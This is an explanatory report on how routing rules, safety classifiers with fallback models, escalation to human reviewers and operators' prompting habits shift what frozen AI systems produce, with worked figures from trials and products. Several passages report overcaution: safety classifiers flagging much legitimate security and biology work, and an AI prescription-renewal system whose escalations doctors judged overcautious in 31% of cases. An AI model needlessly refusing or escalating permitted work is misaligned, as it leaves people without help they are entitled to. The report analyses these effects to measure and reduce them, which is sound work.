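| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity in this table is the share of all these cancers that screening found, so for the AI group it is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55). It can rise because screening finds cancers that would otherwise have appeared before the next round, or because it finds cancers that would have stayed hidden for longer. The trial assigned women at random, so both groups should have started with about the same amount of cancer. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but that group had only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers therefore probably would not have come to light before the next screening.

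Some of these women may have benefited from earlier treatment, while others may have had a cancer that would never have harmed them. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, favours the first explanation because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Interval cancers are a more direct test of whether screening misses fewer dangerous tumours. The 12% reduction in them was not statistically significant, so the trial is good evidence that the routing rule did no harm on this measure but only weak evidence that it helped.

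### Thresholds and readers after the trial

MASAI compared one complete package with standard practice. It did not test the routing separately from the marks on the images, so the extra detections could come from either. It also did not compare different thresholds. If a screening programme sent 20% of exams to two readers, the formula above predicts 40% fewer readings instead of 45%, but the trial doesn't show how many more or fewer cancers the programme would detect.

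Exams can go to a different queue even if the threshold stays fixed. Suppose an update to the mammography equipment, like the one Rotalinti and colleagues cite, raised MASAI's risk scores until 30% of exams counted as high risk. The saving would then fall to 35%. If an update lowered the scores, some exams that used to get two readers would get one.

A radiologist who mainly reads low-risk exams will find cancer less often than before, and the trial does not show how carefully they will read after several years of this work.

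Other trials have used the score in ways that affect radiologists' work differently. In one version of ScreenTrustCAD, AI acted as a third reader alongside two radiologists who did not see its results. Exams that scored above a set level went to a consensus meeting even if both radiologists had judged them normal. Another version replaced one of the two radiologists with AI and found about as many cancers as two radiologists did (a ratio of 1.04). AI-STREAM, in Korea, gave AI support to radiologists who already read alone, and cancer detection rose from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000.

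*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools these two trials with MASAI and gets a detection ratio of 1.13 (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.55), but advises against using this figure because the three trials were designed to answer different questions. A hospital that buys similar software cannot assume it will get MASAI's results unless it also copies MASAI's routing.

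### Learned routers

Companies that offer several language models can train a router to choose between them. Large models usually give better answers but cost more to run, so the router estimates whether the improvement is worth the price. For a request *x*, let *q* be the expected quality of each model's answer and *c* its cost. A simple router uses the large model when

*q_large(x) − q_small(x) > λ · (c_large − c_small)*

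Here *λ* is the improvement in quality that the company requires for each extra unit of cost. Suppose the large model costs 10 cents per request and the small one 1 cent. If the company requires one percentage point of accuracy per extra cent, the router uses the large model when the predicted gain is more than 9 points. If the company doubles *λ* to save money, the predicted gain has to be more than 18 points.

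This change can make both models look worse. Take 100 requests with these invented success rates:

| Type of request | Number | Small model correct | Large model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60 | 95% | 97% |
| Medium | 20 | 75% | 90% |
| Hard | 20 | 40% | 65% |

At first the large model gets the medium and hard requests. After the company doubles *λ*, it gets only the hard ones.

| Requirement for using the large model | Small model's average | Large model's average | Whole product |
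|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of more than 9 points | 95% | 77.5% | 88% |
| Gain of more than 18 points | 90% | 65% | 85% |

The large model's average drops by 12.5 points and the small model's by 5, but the product's overall average drops by only 3. Both models' averages fall because the medium requests, which were the easiest the large model handled, have moved to the small model, where they are the hardest. If the company reversed the change, both averages would rise again. An engineer who monitored only the large model could mistake the drop for a serious fault.

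### The GPT-5 router

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a learned router to choose between a fast model for most questions and a slower reasoning model for harder problems. According to the system card, the router chose based on the type and complexity of the conversation, whether the request needed tools, and what the user explicitly asked for. For example, a user could write "think hard about this" to get the reasoning model.

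After launch, OpenAI also trained the router continuously on records of when users switched models, which answers they preferred and how often answers were correct. If many users switched to the reasoning model for tax questions, the router could learn to send tax questions there from the start. The fast model would then receive fewer of them, and both models would handle a different mix of cases even if their parameters stayed the same.

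Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, described GPT-5 in ChatGPT as a "weird hybrid" of models. Two people could ask similar questions, and one could get a quick reply while the other got a reasoned one. The kind of answer could also change within one conversation, either because the router classified a later question as harder or because the user reached the usage limit and was switched to a mini model.

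AI companies may have used routing before they described it publicly. Fortune (2025) quotes William Falcon, the head of Lightning AI, as saying that the idea of combining several models dates from around 2018. He also pointed out that outsiders can't rule out that GPT-4 used routing, since OpenAI does not reveal how its models work internally. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it said it planned to combine the system's abilities in a single model. This would end switching between models, but a single model can also use more computation on some requests than on others.

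### Safety classifiers and fallback

A router can also sort requests by risk. Anthropic checks requests to its most capable models with safety classifiers, which are small AI systems that look for dangerous content. If a classifier flags a request, the main model declines it, and the software can then send it to another Claude model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* calls this rerouting "fallback". An overloaded server or a rate limit does not trigger it.

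For Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, the destination depends on the topic. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* sets out these rules:

| What the classifier detects | Result |
|---|---|
| Higher-risk cybersecurity, such as writing exploits | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Dual-use biology, such as virology or toxicology | Opus 5 answers |
| Certain work on building advanced language models | Opus 5 answers |
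| Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning | No model answers |

The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, saved memory and web search results. A harmless question can therefore trigger fallback if the search returns a page about malware. Anthropic also says it considers signals of an account's trustworthiness, so the same text may go to different models for different users.

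Fallback moves some security and biology requests from Opus 5.5 to older models. Many of these requests are probably harmless, because dangerous requests are rare and, as in medical screening, testing for something rare produces many false alarms. Suppose 1,000 out of a million requests are dangerous, and a classifier has a sensitivity and specificity of 99%. It would flag 990 dangerous requests and 9,990 harmless ones, so about 91% of the requests it sent to the fallback model would be harmless. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic acknowledges that legitimate work can trigger the classifiers. *Classifier Fallback & Billing* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) describes the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, as deliberately conservative.

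By default, Claude's apps switch a conversation to a less capable model when a request triggers a classifier. The app notifies the user of the switch and labels the answer with the model that wrote it. The conversation stays with the less capable model until the user switches back, so someone who asks about a security exploit and then wants help with a report will get the report from Opus 4.8. Switching back may not help for long, because the original request is still in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again. If the user has turned automatic switching off, the conversation pauses instead of changing models.

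Developers who use the API get a refusal unless they set up fallback. If they do, the API usually sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. If the fallback model has reached its own rate limit, the API returns the refusal. An application could therefore refuse more requests on busy days even if the models and classifiers haven't changed.

The way an application displays replies can also affect their content, because it affects what text the fallback model receives. If the reply appears on screen as the model writes it, a classifier can interrupt it partway, and the fallback model continues from the unfinished text without the first model's reasoning. If the application waits for the complete reply, the fallback model starts from the beginning.

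### Changes to the classifiers after release

Anthropic has changed these rules several times while the models were in use. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company started with a very broad biology classifier so that it could release the model sooner, then worked to make the classifier more precise. According to The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'*, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules that separate allowed from restricted content and retraining the classifier. Fable 5 could then answer biology questions that it had previously passed on. This could have raised or lowered its average performance on biology, depending on how difficult those questions were.

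The fallback options have also changed. Fable 5 launched with Opus 4.8 as its fallback model, and Anthropic's *Fallback credit* now also lists Opus 5 as a permitted target. Developers who choose the API's default setting get whichever model Anthropic currently recommends for the topic. They can instead name their own fallback models, but Anthropic's classifier still determines which requests need one.

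Classifiers also differ between models. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* reports that the cybersecurity classifiers trigger about 85% less often on Opus 5 than on Fable 5. A company that switches between the two therefore also changes the share of its security requests that its main model answers. Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 that it has temporarily chosen a wider safety margin for the cybersecurity classifiers while it works to reduce false alarms, so further changes are likely for that model.

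### What a benchmark score covers

When fallback is enabled, a model's published test score may include another model's answers. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* gives Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests. The full label is "Adaptive Reasoning, Max Effort, Default Fallback". "Default Fallback" most likely refers to the API's default setting, in which case the score includes answers from Opus 5 or Opus 4.8 wherever a classifier intervened.

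*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in the same index. Evaluators had to choose between a "pure" test of the model's abilities and a "practical" one that included refusals and fallbacks.

How an evaluator scores the tasks that a classifier flags can affect the result more than the difference between two models. Suppose a model can solve 70% of tasks, its fallback model can solve 60%, and the classifier flags 8% of the tasks, which are no harder than the rest. The main model would score 70% without the classifier, 69.2% if the fallback model answered the flagged tasks, and 64.4% if the evaluator counted each refusal as a failure. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 scored 61 and Fable 5 with fallback scored 60 in an earlier edition of the Intelligence Index. Because one score includes fallback answers, a one-point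 gap is too small to show which model is more capable.

Evaluators can reduce the ambiguity by recording which model gave each answer. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, does this automatically. But its fallback setting works only with Anthropic's own API. If a tester runs the same evaluation through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, Inspect displays a warning and ignores the setting, so flagged tasks end in refusals.

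Safety test results can also differ from what customers experience. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer, without the additional safeguards used in production. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Customers use the model with its classifiers switched on, so the product may block requests that the model alone would have carried out. Opus 5.5 also helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but a customer with the same task may get an answer from Opus 4.8.

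## How escalation to people changes decisions and records

When a model escalates a case, the person who takes over may reach a different answer, so the escalation rule affects what the organisation decides. It also affects what the organisation learns, because the reviewer's answer is often the only evidence of whether the model was right. Even if the model is frozen, decisions and records can drift when it escalates more cases or when the reviewers change.

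### What triggers an escalation

Many systems escalate to a person when the model's confidence is low. A classifier outputs a probability with its answer, which can serve as the measure of confidence. For a language model, software can estimate confidence by asking the same question several times and counting how many answers agree. Systems can also escalate when the predicted risk is high, since a hospital may want a doctor to see every high-risk patient, even when the model's confidence is high.

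A case may also go to a person because it needs a step that the model isn't allowed to take. In Utah, an AI system renews prescriptions under a state pilot. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system is barred from starting new prescriptions, changing treatment plans or handling controlled substances. Escalation can also begin when a user asks for a person or an agent stops to ask its operator a question.

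Each trigger reacts to different changes. Missing inputs or worsening calibration can push more cases past a confidence threshold even when the threshold stays the same. Requests for a person may rise after a price increase. The questions an agent itself raises depend on its model. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that language models differ widely in how readily they escalate, and that neither size nor architecture predicts the difference. The models also misjudged their own accuracy, sometimes in opposite directions within one model family. Longer reasoning, together with a prompt that framed the choice in terms of costs, brought their escalation decisions close to optimal. The tests covered only simple predictions with two possible answers, but they suggest that a company could change how often an unchanged model escalates by editing its prompt.

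### Early and late handovers at Taobao

The trigger for escalation also affects how much a person can still do to help. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report a randomised experiment at Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, in August 2024. For 17 days, 302 customer service workers supervised an AI agent that handled standard requests, while 345 others answered every chat themselves. Monitoring software passed a chat to the worker if the agent could not handle the request or the customer seemed frustrated. Workers could also step in on their own judgement.

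The agent handled 11,069 chats, and a person took over in 65% of them. Wang and colleagues compared each group with similar chats that workers had handled alone:

| Reason for the handover | Share of chats | Length of chat | Customer rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request beyond the agent's abilities | 44.1% | +19.1% | no clear change |
| Customer frustration | 8.6% | +40.8% | −0.93 |
| Worker's own judgement | 12.3% | +9.5% | −0.52 |
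| No handover | 35.0% | −64.6% | −0.86 |

The software tended to detect frustration late in the chat. Workers who took over at that point wrote fewer messages and did less to find a solution, and the share of these customers who came back within a week with the same problem was 6 percentage points higher. Wang and colleagues conclude that early handovers work better. Although the workers were assigned at random, the reasons for handover were not random. The comparison matched chats on twelve characteristics, but these may not identify customers who would have become just as angry with a human, so part of the gap could come from the customers rather than the timing.

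If late handovers cause some of the harm, a less sensitive frustration detector would send workers fewer chats, and those chats would be harder to rescue.

### When a review is worth its cost

The basic rule for handing over a decision goes back to C. K. Chow's work on character recognition in the 1950s. Let *p* be the chance that the model is wrong about a case, *e* the cost of an error and *c* the cost of a review. The system should hand the case over when

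*p · e > c*

If an error costs $50 and a review costs $5, the system should escalate every case where the model is more than 10% likely to be wrong. Researchers call this kind of escalation abstention, or rejection learning.

The rule treats every review as correct and gives each one the same penalty, but reviewers make mistakes too. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that is unsure about a form of melanoma without the usual dark pigment. The rule sends these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is worse than the model at recognising this form, the patients would be better off with the model's uncertain answer.

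Their alternative, learning to defer, trains the model and the handover rule together to minimise the loss of the whole system:

*L = −Σᵢ [(1 − sᵢ) · ℓ(yᵢ, aᵢ) + sᵢ · ℓ(yᵢ, bᵢ)]*

Here *i* numbers the cases, and *yᵢ* is the true answer, 1 for yes and 0 for no. The model gives "yes" the probability *aᵢ*, and the reviewer gives it *bᵢ*. The switch *sᵢ* is 1 if the system hands the case to the reviewer and 0 if the model answers, so only one term counts for each case. The function *ℓ* is the logarithm of the probability given to the true answer. It is −0.11 for a probability of 90% and −0.69 for 50%, and the minus sign in front of the sum turns these scores into penalties. If the reviewer's term is the same number for every case, the formula reduces to rejection learning.

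Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, extended the method to more than two possible answers. The simplest version of their loss counts wrong decisions:

*L(h, r) = E[1(h(x) ≠ y) · 1(r(x) = 0) + 1(m ≠ y) · 1(r(x) = 1)]*

For a case with input *x* and true answer *y*, the model answers *h(x)* and the reviewer answers *m*. The handover rule *r(x)* is 1 for a handover and 0 otherwise. The symbol 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false, and *E* is the average over all cases. *L* is therefore the share of cases that the system as a whole gets wrong. It is lowest if the system hands over whenever

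*P(m = y | x) ≥ maxₖ P(y = k | x)*

The left side is the reviewer's chance of being right about a case with input *x*. The right side is the chance that the most likely answer, *k*, is right, which is the best any model can do from *x* alone. A reviewer can do better by using information the model doesn't have, such as a conversation with the patient.

With the dollar figures above, a review is worth its cost if the model's error rate is more than 10 percentage points higher than the reviewer's.

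### When the reviewers change

Developers have to estimate the reviewer's chance of being right from past decisions. Madras and colleagues treat the reviewer as "a fixed, unknown black-box", and Mozannar and Sontag use a sample of the expert's earlier answers to fit their rule for when to defer. In a working organisation, the reviewer's accuracy can change as experienced staff leave, workloads grow and screens show different information.

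Suppose the model is wrong about 20% of one type of case and reviewers are wrong about 5%. Each review costs $5 and prevents 0.15 errors on average, worth $7.50, so the rule sends these cases to reviewers. Then the workload doubles, and reviewers start to get 15% of them wrong. A review now prevents errors worth only $2.50 on average, but the rule keeps sending the cases.

The opposite mistake is harder to notice. Suppose that on another type of case the model is wrong 12% of the time and reviewers 5%. The 7-point gap is too small to justify escalation, so the model decides. If better records then cut the reviewers' error rate to 1%, the gap grows to 11 points and the cases should go to them. But the data won't show the improvement, because reviewers never receive these cases.

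Reviewers' accuracy can vary a lot even within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) cites a decline in sensitivity from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms read without a break. A daily dip like this reverses overnight, so it is not drift in itself, but longer shifts could make it a lasting part of the system.

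Mou and colleagues tested how much accuracy a fixed rule loses. They simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three real people labelling everyday images. With the simulated expert based on one person, whose accuracy fell sharply towards the end, a rule that ignored time got 90.4% of the images right, and a rule that used time and the expert's recent results got 93.7%. When the researchers replayed the three people's actual answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the last could be chance. In a similar simulation with chest X-rays, the average AUROC rose from 0.792 to 0.836, but the researchers had exaggerated the radiologists' decline to make the methods easier to tell apart.

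Most of the gain came from learning a regular pattern in advance. Withholding all feedback about the expert's recent answers reduced the gain by at most 0.36 points. When the expert's accuracy unexpectedly but temporarily dropped by 15 points, feedback added only 0.58 points. The method is therefore better suited to predictable changes in accuracy, such as an afternoon slump, than to unpredictable ones, such as those a new team of reviewers might bring.

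### When escalations exceed capacity

An escalation rule can fail even with perfect reviewers if there are too few of them. For example, an organisation might handle 1,000 cases a day, of which the system escalates 100, the most its reviewers can handle. Then more inputs start to arrive late, the model's confidence falls, and escalations rise to 150 a day. The queue grows by 50 cases a day. After ten days, 500 cases are waiting, and a new one has to wait five days.

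The organisation stops the queue growing by raising the threshold for escalation until only 100 cases a day qualify, but the system now decides 50 cases a day that a person would previously have reviewed. If the model is wrong about 20% of them, that adds 10 uncorrected errors a day.

The higher threshold also leaves the backlog at 500 cases. Reviewers spend all their time on the 100 new cases each day, so the wait remains five days. To clear the backlog in 20 days without hiring anyone, the organisation would have to cut escalations further, to 75 a day, and let the model decide another 25.

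Social media companies face this problem on a much larger scale. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers at Facebook in 2023, or 4 million posts per reviewer each month. Platforms often use two fixed thresholds. Software removes posts with a high harmfulness score, keeps those with a low score and sends the ones in between to reviewers. On a busy day, reviewers can't keep up with the middle group, and harmful posts stay online while they wait for review. On a quiet day, reviewers have spare time in which they could have corrected the software's mistakes on posts just outside that group.

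Lykouris and Weng propose a threshold that moves with the queue. The system sends a post for review if the expected harm of deciding automatically is greater than the cost of the extra delay, which it estimates from the number of similar posts already waiting. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, apply the same idea to language models. In their version the total cost of each time step is

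*c_hold · B + c_exp · A + c_e · (1 − A) · (1 − Y)*

*B* is the number of cases in the queue, and *c_hold* is the cost of keeping a case waiting for one step. *A* is 1 if the system escalates the new case, at a cost of *c_exp*, and 0 if it accepts the model's answer. *Y* is 1 if that answer is right, so the error cost *c_e* applies only when the system accepts a wrong answer.

In the example above, suppose each day of waiting costs $1.50. With a five-day queue, a review costs $5 plus $7.50 in delay, so it is worthwhile only if the model has more than a 25% chance of being wrong. When the queue is empty, this threshold goes back to 10%. The 50 borderline cases, with their 20% error rate, should therefore go to reviewers in quiet periods and to the model in busy ones, which no fixed threshold can achieve. Saketos and colleagues also count the delay each new case causes for later ones, which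 raises the threshold further.

They tested their method on mathematics and medical exam questions. Taking the queue into account made a difference only when questions arrived faster than experts could answer them, but then the difference was large. Both proposals assume that reviewers are always right, and neither comes from a trial with working reviewers.

An organisation can also decide in advance what to do when the queue gets too long. Sebin and Karaman Sebin recommend that when the queue exceeds capacity, hospitals carry out a planned response, such as changing the threshold, adding staff or restricting the model to fewer patients. They have not tested this plan in practice.

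Escalations are hard to count accurately because changes in an assistant's replies may not match changes in how many customers reach a person. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a live comparison of two versions of a conversational assistant. The share of replies that sent a customer to a human agent on request was 5.60% with the old version and 3.08% with the new one. Replies that only offered a human agent fell from 9.56% to 2.49%. The rate at which customers actually reached a human agent hardly changed, from 8.56% to 8.20%, so a manager who planned staffing from the first measure would have wrongly expected 45% fewer cases.

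### Errors that nobody checks

Escalation also determines which of the model's mistakes people discover. If reviewers check only escalated cases, outcome labels exist only for those cases, which researchers call the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, attributes the problem to evaluating a system with data from the same decision process that the evaluators want to improve.

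Here are the organisation's 1,000 daily cases again, grouped by the model's confidence, with invented error rates:

| Model's confidence | Cases | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Next lowest | 50 | 10 (20%) |
| All others | 850 | 17 (2%) |

The model is wrong about 57 of the 1,000 cases, or 5.7%. Nobody in the organisation knows this figure. What they see depends on the threshold:

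| | Before the threshold rises | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 150 | 100 |
| Errors reviewers find | 40 | 30 |
| Measured error rate | 27% | 30% |
| Errors nobody finds | 17 | 27 |

The model has not changed, but the number of errors that reach customers has risen by more than half. A manager will think the model has got slightly worse if they watch the measured error rate, or that it has improved if they count the errors that reviewers find.

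Routing rules that keep cases away from people have the same effect. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* examined what would happen if the Norwegian breast screening programme let software dismiss low-risk exams. The software scored 99,489 exams from 1 to 10. If radiologists skipped exams that scored 5 or less, they would read 55.4% fewer exams, and the software would dismiss 15 of the 688 cancers found at screening. If they skipped exams that scored 7 or less, they would read 70.8% fewer, and the software would dismiss 21. The researchers could count the six additional cancers because radiologists had read those exams. If the programme had already used the higher cut-off, its screening records would have shown six fewer cancers than with the lower one, and nothing in them would have indicated that those cancers had been missed.

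A system that adjusts its own escalation rule can get stuck with a bad one because it only gets labels for the cases it escalates, a problem known as selective labels. Suppose a frozen model is right 70% of the time when it reports medium confidence. The first five such cases that people review have a 17% chance of all being correct. The system may then stop escalating medium-confidence cases, and without new reviews it has no data to correct the mistake. The algorithm by Saketos and colleagues avoids this by starting from a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy and raising it only as completed reviews support it.

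### Reviewing a random sample

The most direct remedy is for reviewers to check a random sample of the cases that the system did not escalate. After the threshold has risen, there are 900 such cases a day, and the model is wrong about 27 of them, or 3%. If the organisation pays for 20 extra reviews a day, reviewers will check 600 cases in 30 days and find about 18 errors. This gives an estimated error rate of 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6% to 4.4%.

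The organisation can now calculate the model's overall error rate by weighting the two groups by size:

*(100 · 30% + 900 · 3%) / 1,000 = 5.7%*

Moving the threshold changes the error rate among escalated cases but not this figure, so a change in this figure is a sign that something else has changed.

The sample costs $100 a day at $5 per review, and it catches 0.6 errors a day on average, which saves $30. Its main value is the estimate, which the organisation can't get any other way if the truth comes out only through a review. By the basic escalation rule, though, these reviews are a waste of money, and a manager under pressure to cut costs may well cancel them.

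If there is no money for extra reviews, reviewing the sample means leaving 20 escalated cases a day unreviewed. If the model is wrong about a quarter of those, five errors a day that reviewers would have corrected now go through, while reviewing the sample catches fewer than one.

The organisation also needs four times as many reviews to halve the width of the confidence interval. Rare errors may not appear in the sample at all. If the model makes a serious mistake in one case in 1,000, a sample of 600 has a 55% chance of containing none.

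Lykouris and Weng argue that setting aside a fixed group of reviewers for labelling wastes capacity, because the number of posts fluctuates. Their system instead gives priority to posts whose labels would most improve its future decisions, and allows only one of these in the queue at a time. This uses fewer reviews than a random sample but gives a less direct estimate of the overall error rate. Mou and colleagues suggest occasional extra handovers because a system that has stopped relying on a tired reviewer needs new answers from that reviewer to detect whether they have recovered.

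### Utah's prescription pilot

In Utah's prescription renewal pilot, reviewers can learn from cases that the AI system did not escalate. Doctronic, which runs the pilot, lets patients renew about 190 common medicines online for $4. The AI system checks the patient's prescription history, asks some questions and either recommends a renewal or passes the request to a doctor. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review) reported at the launch in January 2026 that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine before the system worked alone. *Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes an intermediate stage in which doctors review the next 1,000 requests after the prescriptions have gone out.

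TechTarget reports the state's published results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated 28%. Doctors reviewed both groups and considered 31% of the escalations overcautious. They wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, in 9% of the recommended renewals.

Out of 1,000 requests, this comes to about 87 unnecessary escalations and 65 recommendations that a doctor would not have approved without further checks. If doctors had seen only the escalated requests, the system's only fault would have seemed to be too much caution. The obvious response would have been to escalate less, which could have added to the 65 recommendations they hadn't seen. State officials said they would like to reduce the overcaution eventually but were in no hurry.

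A doctor's agreement is also weaker evidence than a patient's outcome. The doctors judged each renewal from information the AI system had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem it had failed to ask about.

Later figures look very different. According to Nonalgorithmic, which cites reporting by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the radio station KUER, Doctronic told the state that it had received 2,317 requests from January to September and that the AI had completed fewer than 600 of them, or at most 26%. That count may exclude renewals that the system recommended and a doctor then checked, so the low share does not necessarily mean that escalations had risen sharply. Doctronic also claims 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events, but these are the company's own figures.

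At most one class of medicine can have passed both review stages by September, because two would have needed 2,500 requests and there were only 2,317. After a class passes, the system calls a doctor only when its own rules require it. The state will then learn about recommendations like those 65 only if someone keeps reviewing a sample of the system's recommendations.

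## How operators change what they enter

Operators learn from using a system, and what they learn affects what they type into it. When a person writes the model's input, that input depends on which task they bring and on how they describe it. Write *Dₜ(z)* for the share of tasks of type *z* that operators bring to the model at time *t*, and *wₜ(x|z)* for the chance that they enter such a task as text *x*. The mix of inputs is then

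*Pₜ(x) = Σ_z Dₜ(z) · wₜ(x|z)*

Operators change *D* when they stop using the model for one type of task or start using it for another. They change *w* when they learn to state a task better, shorten or standardise their entries, or word an entry to get or avoid a particular output. Any of these changes can make a frozen model's behaviour drift, for better or worse.

### Learning to state a task

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured how much users' wording adds to a model's results. In December 2023 they asked people to reproduce a target picture with an image generator. They randomly assigned each person to OpenAI's DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 rewrote every prompt. Participants didn't know which model they were using. They had 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts,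 and the best fifth won a bonus. The model kept no memory of earlier attempts, so users had to write a better prompt to get a better picture. The analysis covers 1,893 people and 18,560 prompts.

To score a prompt, the researchers generated ten images from it and used a neural network to measure how similar each one was to the target. People with DALL-E 3 scored higher on average than people with DALL-E 2, but they had also written different prompts. The researchers therefore replayed each group's prompts on both models.

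| Prompts written by | Run on | Similarity, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 users | DALL-E 2 | – |
| DALL-E 2 users | DALL-E 3 | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 users | DALL-E 3 | +0.0164 |
| DALL-E 3 users | DALL-E 2 | +0.0020 (could be chance) |

Running the old prompts on the better model produces 51% of the total gain. The rest comes from the prompts DALL-E 3 users wrote, which were 24% longer than the other group's, a difference that grew over the ten attempts. Nouns and adjectives made up about the same share of the words in both groups, so the extra words were probably description rather than padding.

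The second and third rows are the relevant ones for drift. Both use the same model, and the results differ only because people gave it different text. In the last row, the longer prompts brought no clear benefit on DALL-E 2, which shows that better wording helps only if the model can use it.

The total gain was modest, about 0.19 standard deviations, and the even split is a rough estimate. The p-value of 0.024 for the users' contribution implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.001 to 0.015, from almost none of the gain to most of it.

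Software that rewrites prompts can cancel what users have learned. Among users whose prompts GPT-4 rewrote, DALL-E 3's advantage shrank by 58%. GPT-4 often added details that users hadn't asked for, and they couldn't correct this because they never saw the rewritten text.

Both image models are now old, and one short session can't show habits that form over months. A later study of text models, *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), examines records of real conversations from 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The amount of variation in a person's wording differed significantly between their last few sessions with the old model and their first few with the new one. The paper suggests that a new model may prompt people to start exploring again. The study follows the same people over time, which Jahani and colleagues didn't do, but it doesn't replicate their experiment.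 The users chose when to switch and may have brought new tasks to GPT-4, and a change in wording doesn't show how much the answers improved.

### Shorter and more standard entries

Experience can also lead people to write less. Jahani and colleagues describe a user's effort with a simple formula. The quality of the result is

*Q = 1 − e^(−θsx)*

where *θ* is the model's capacity, *s* is the user's skill and *x* is the effort they put into the prompt. If each unit of effort costs *k*, the user does best with

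*x\* = ln(θs/k) / (θs)*

The paper describes effort as rising with the model's capacity. In the formula, however, it rises only until quality reaches 63%, and then it falls. Skill and capacity play the same role, so this also applies to someone who is getting better at using a frozen model. Take *θ* = 1 and *k* = 0.1:

| User's skill | Best effort | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 3.5 | 50% |
| 0.27 | 3.7 | 63% |
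| 0.50 | 3.2 | 80% |
| 1.00 | 2.3 | 90% |

This user puts in slightly more effort at first and much less later, and the results keep improving. Shorter prompts can therefore be a sign of skill, but they can also be a sign of haste if the operator leaves out something the model needed. An organisation that tracks only the length of entries can't tell skill from haste.

People who repeat a task often may save a template and change only the details. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) finds that prompts tend to become more specific over time and that heavy users' prompts look more like templates. One such prompt asks for a very short, clear reply to whatever message the user pastes in. Heavy and light users are different people, so the comparison doesn't prove that frequent use causes the habit. The paper also finds that a model trained to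 follow one set of real users' instructions may follow instructions less well when users' prompts shift.

Templates make outputs more consistent, and they help if they have a field for everything the model needs. If they don't, the same information is missing from every case. For example, ten support agents who write freely may each forget the product's version number now and then, but if all ten adopt a template with no field for it, the model never gets it. Operators can also keep using a template after the model it was written for has been replaced. Jahani and colleagues warn that people who tune their habits to one version may find it harder to adapt to the next.

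### Choosing different tasks

Suppose a model succeeds at 90% of summaries and 40% of spreadsheet tasks. At first, employees use it equally for both, so it succeeds 65% of the time. After some failures, they do most spreadsheet tasks themselves, and nine in ten of the remaining requests are summaries. The success rate rises to 85%, although neither the model nor the employees' prompts have improved.

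This adaptation usually helps the employees, who waste less time on failed attempts, but it also hides what the model can do. If the company installs a new model that succeeds at 80% of spreadsheet tasks, the overall rate will rise by only 4 points, from 85% to 89%, instead of the 20 points it would have risen with the original mix of tasks.

*When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) discusses this problem for companies that test new models on their users. If a new model improves on tasks that people have learned to avoid, the improvement may not show up in an experiment until they try those tasks again. The paper suggests treating changes in what people ask for as indirect feedback. In the example, a fall in spreadsheet requests would reveal a weakness that the rising success rate hides.

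Experimenters often discard data from the start of a test, when users are still getting used to a change. According to the paper, this can make a comparison of two models worse. Both groups begin with similar prompts, which diverge once each group has seen its model's replies, so discarding the early data removes the period when the two models received similar prompts.

### Novices and experts in Claude Code

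Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, which record both what users asked for and how they worded it. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than it corrected them.

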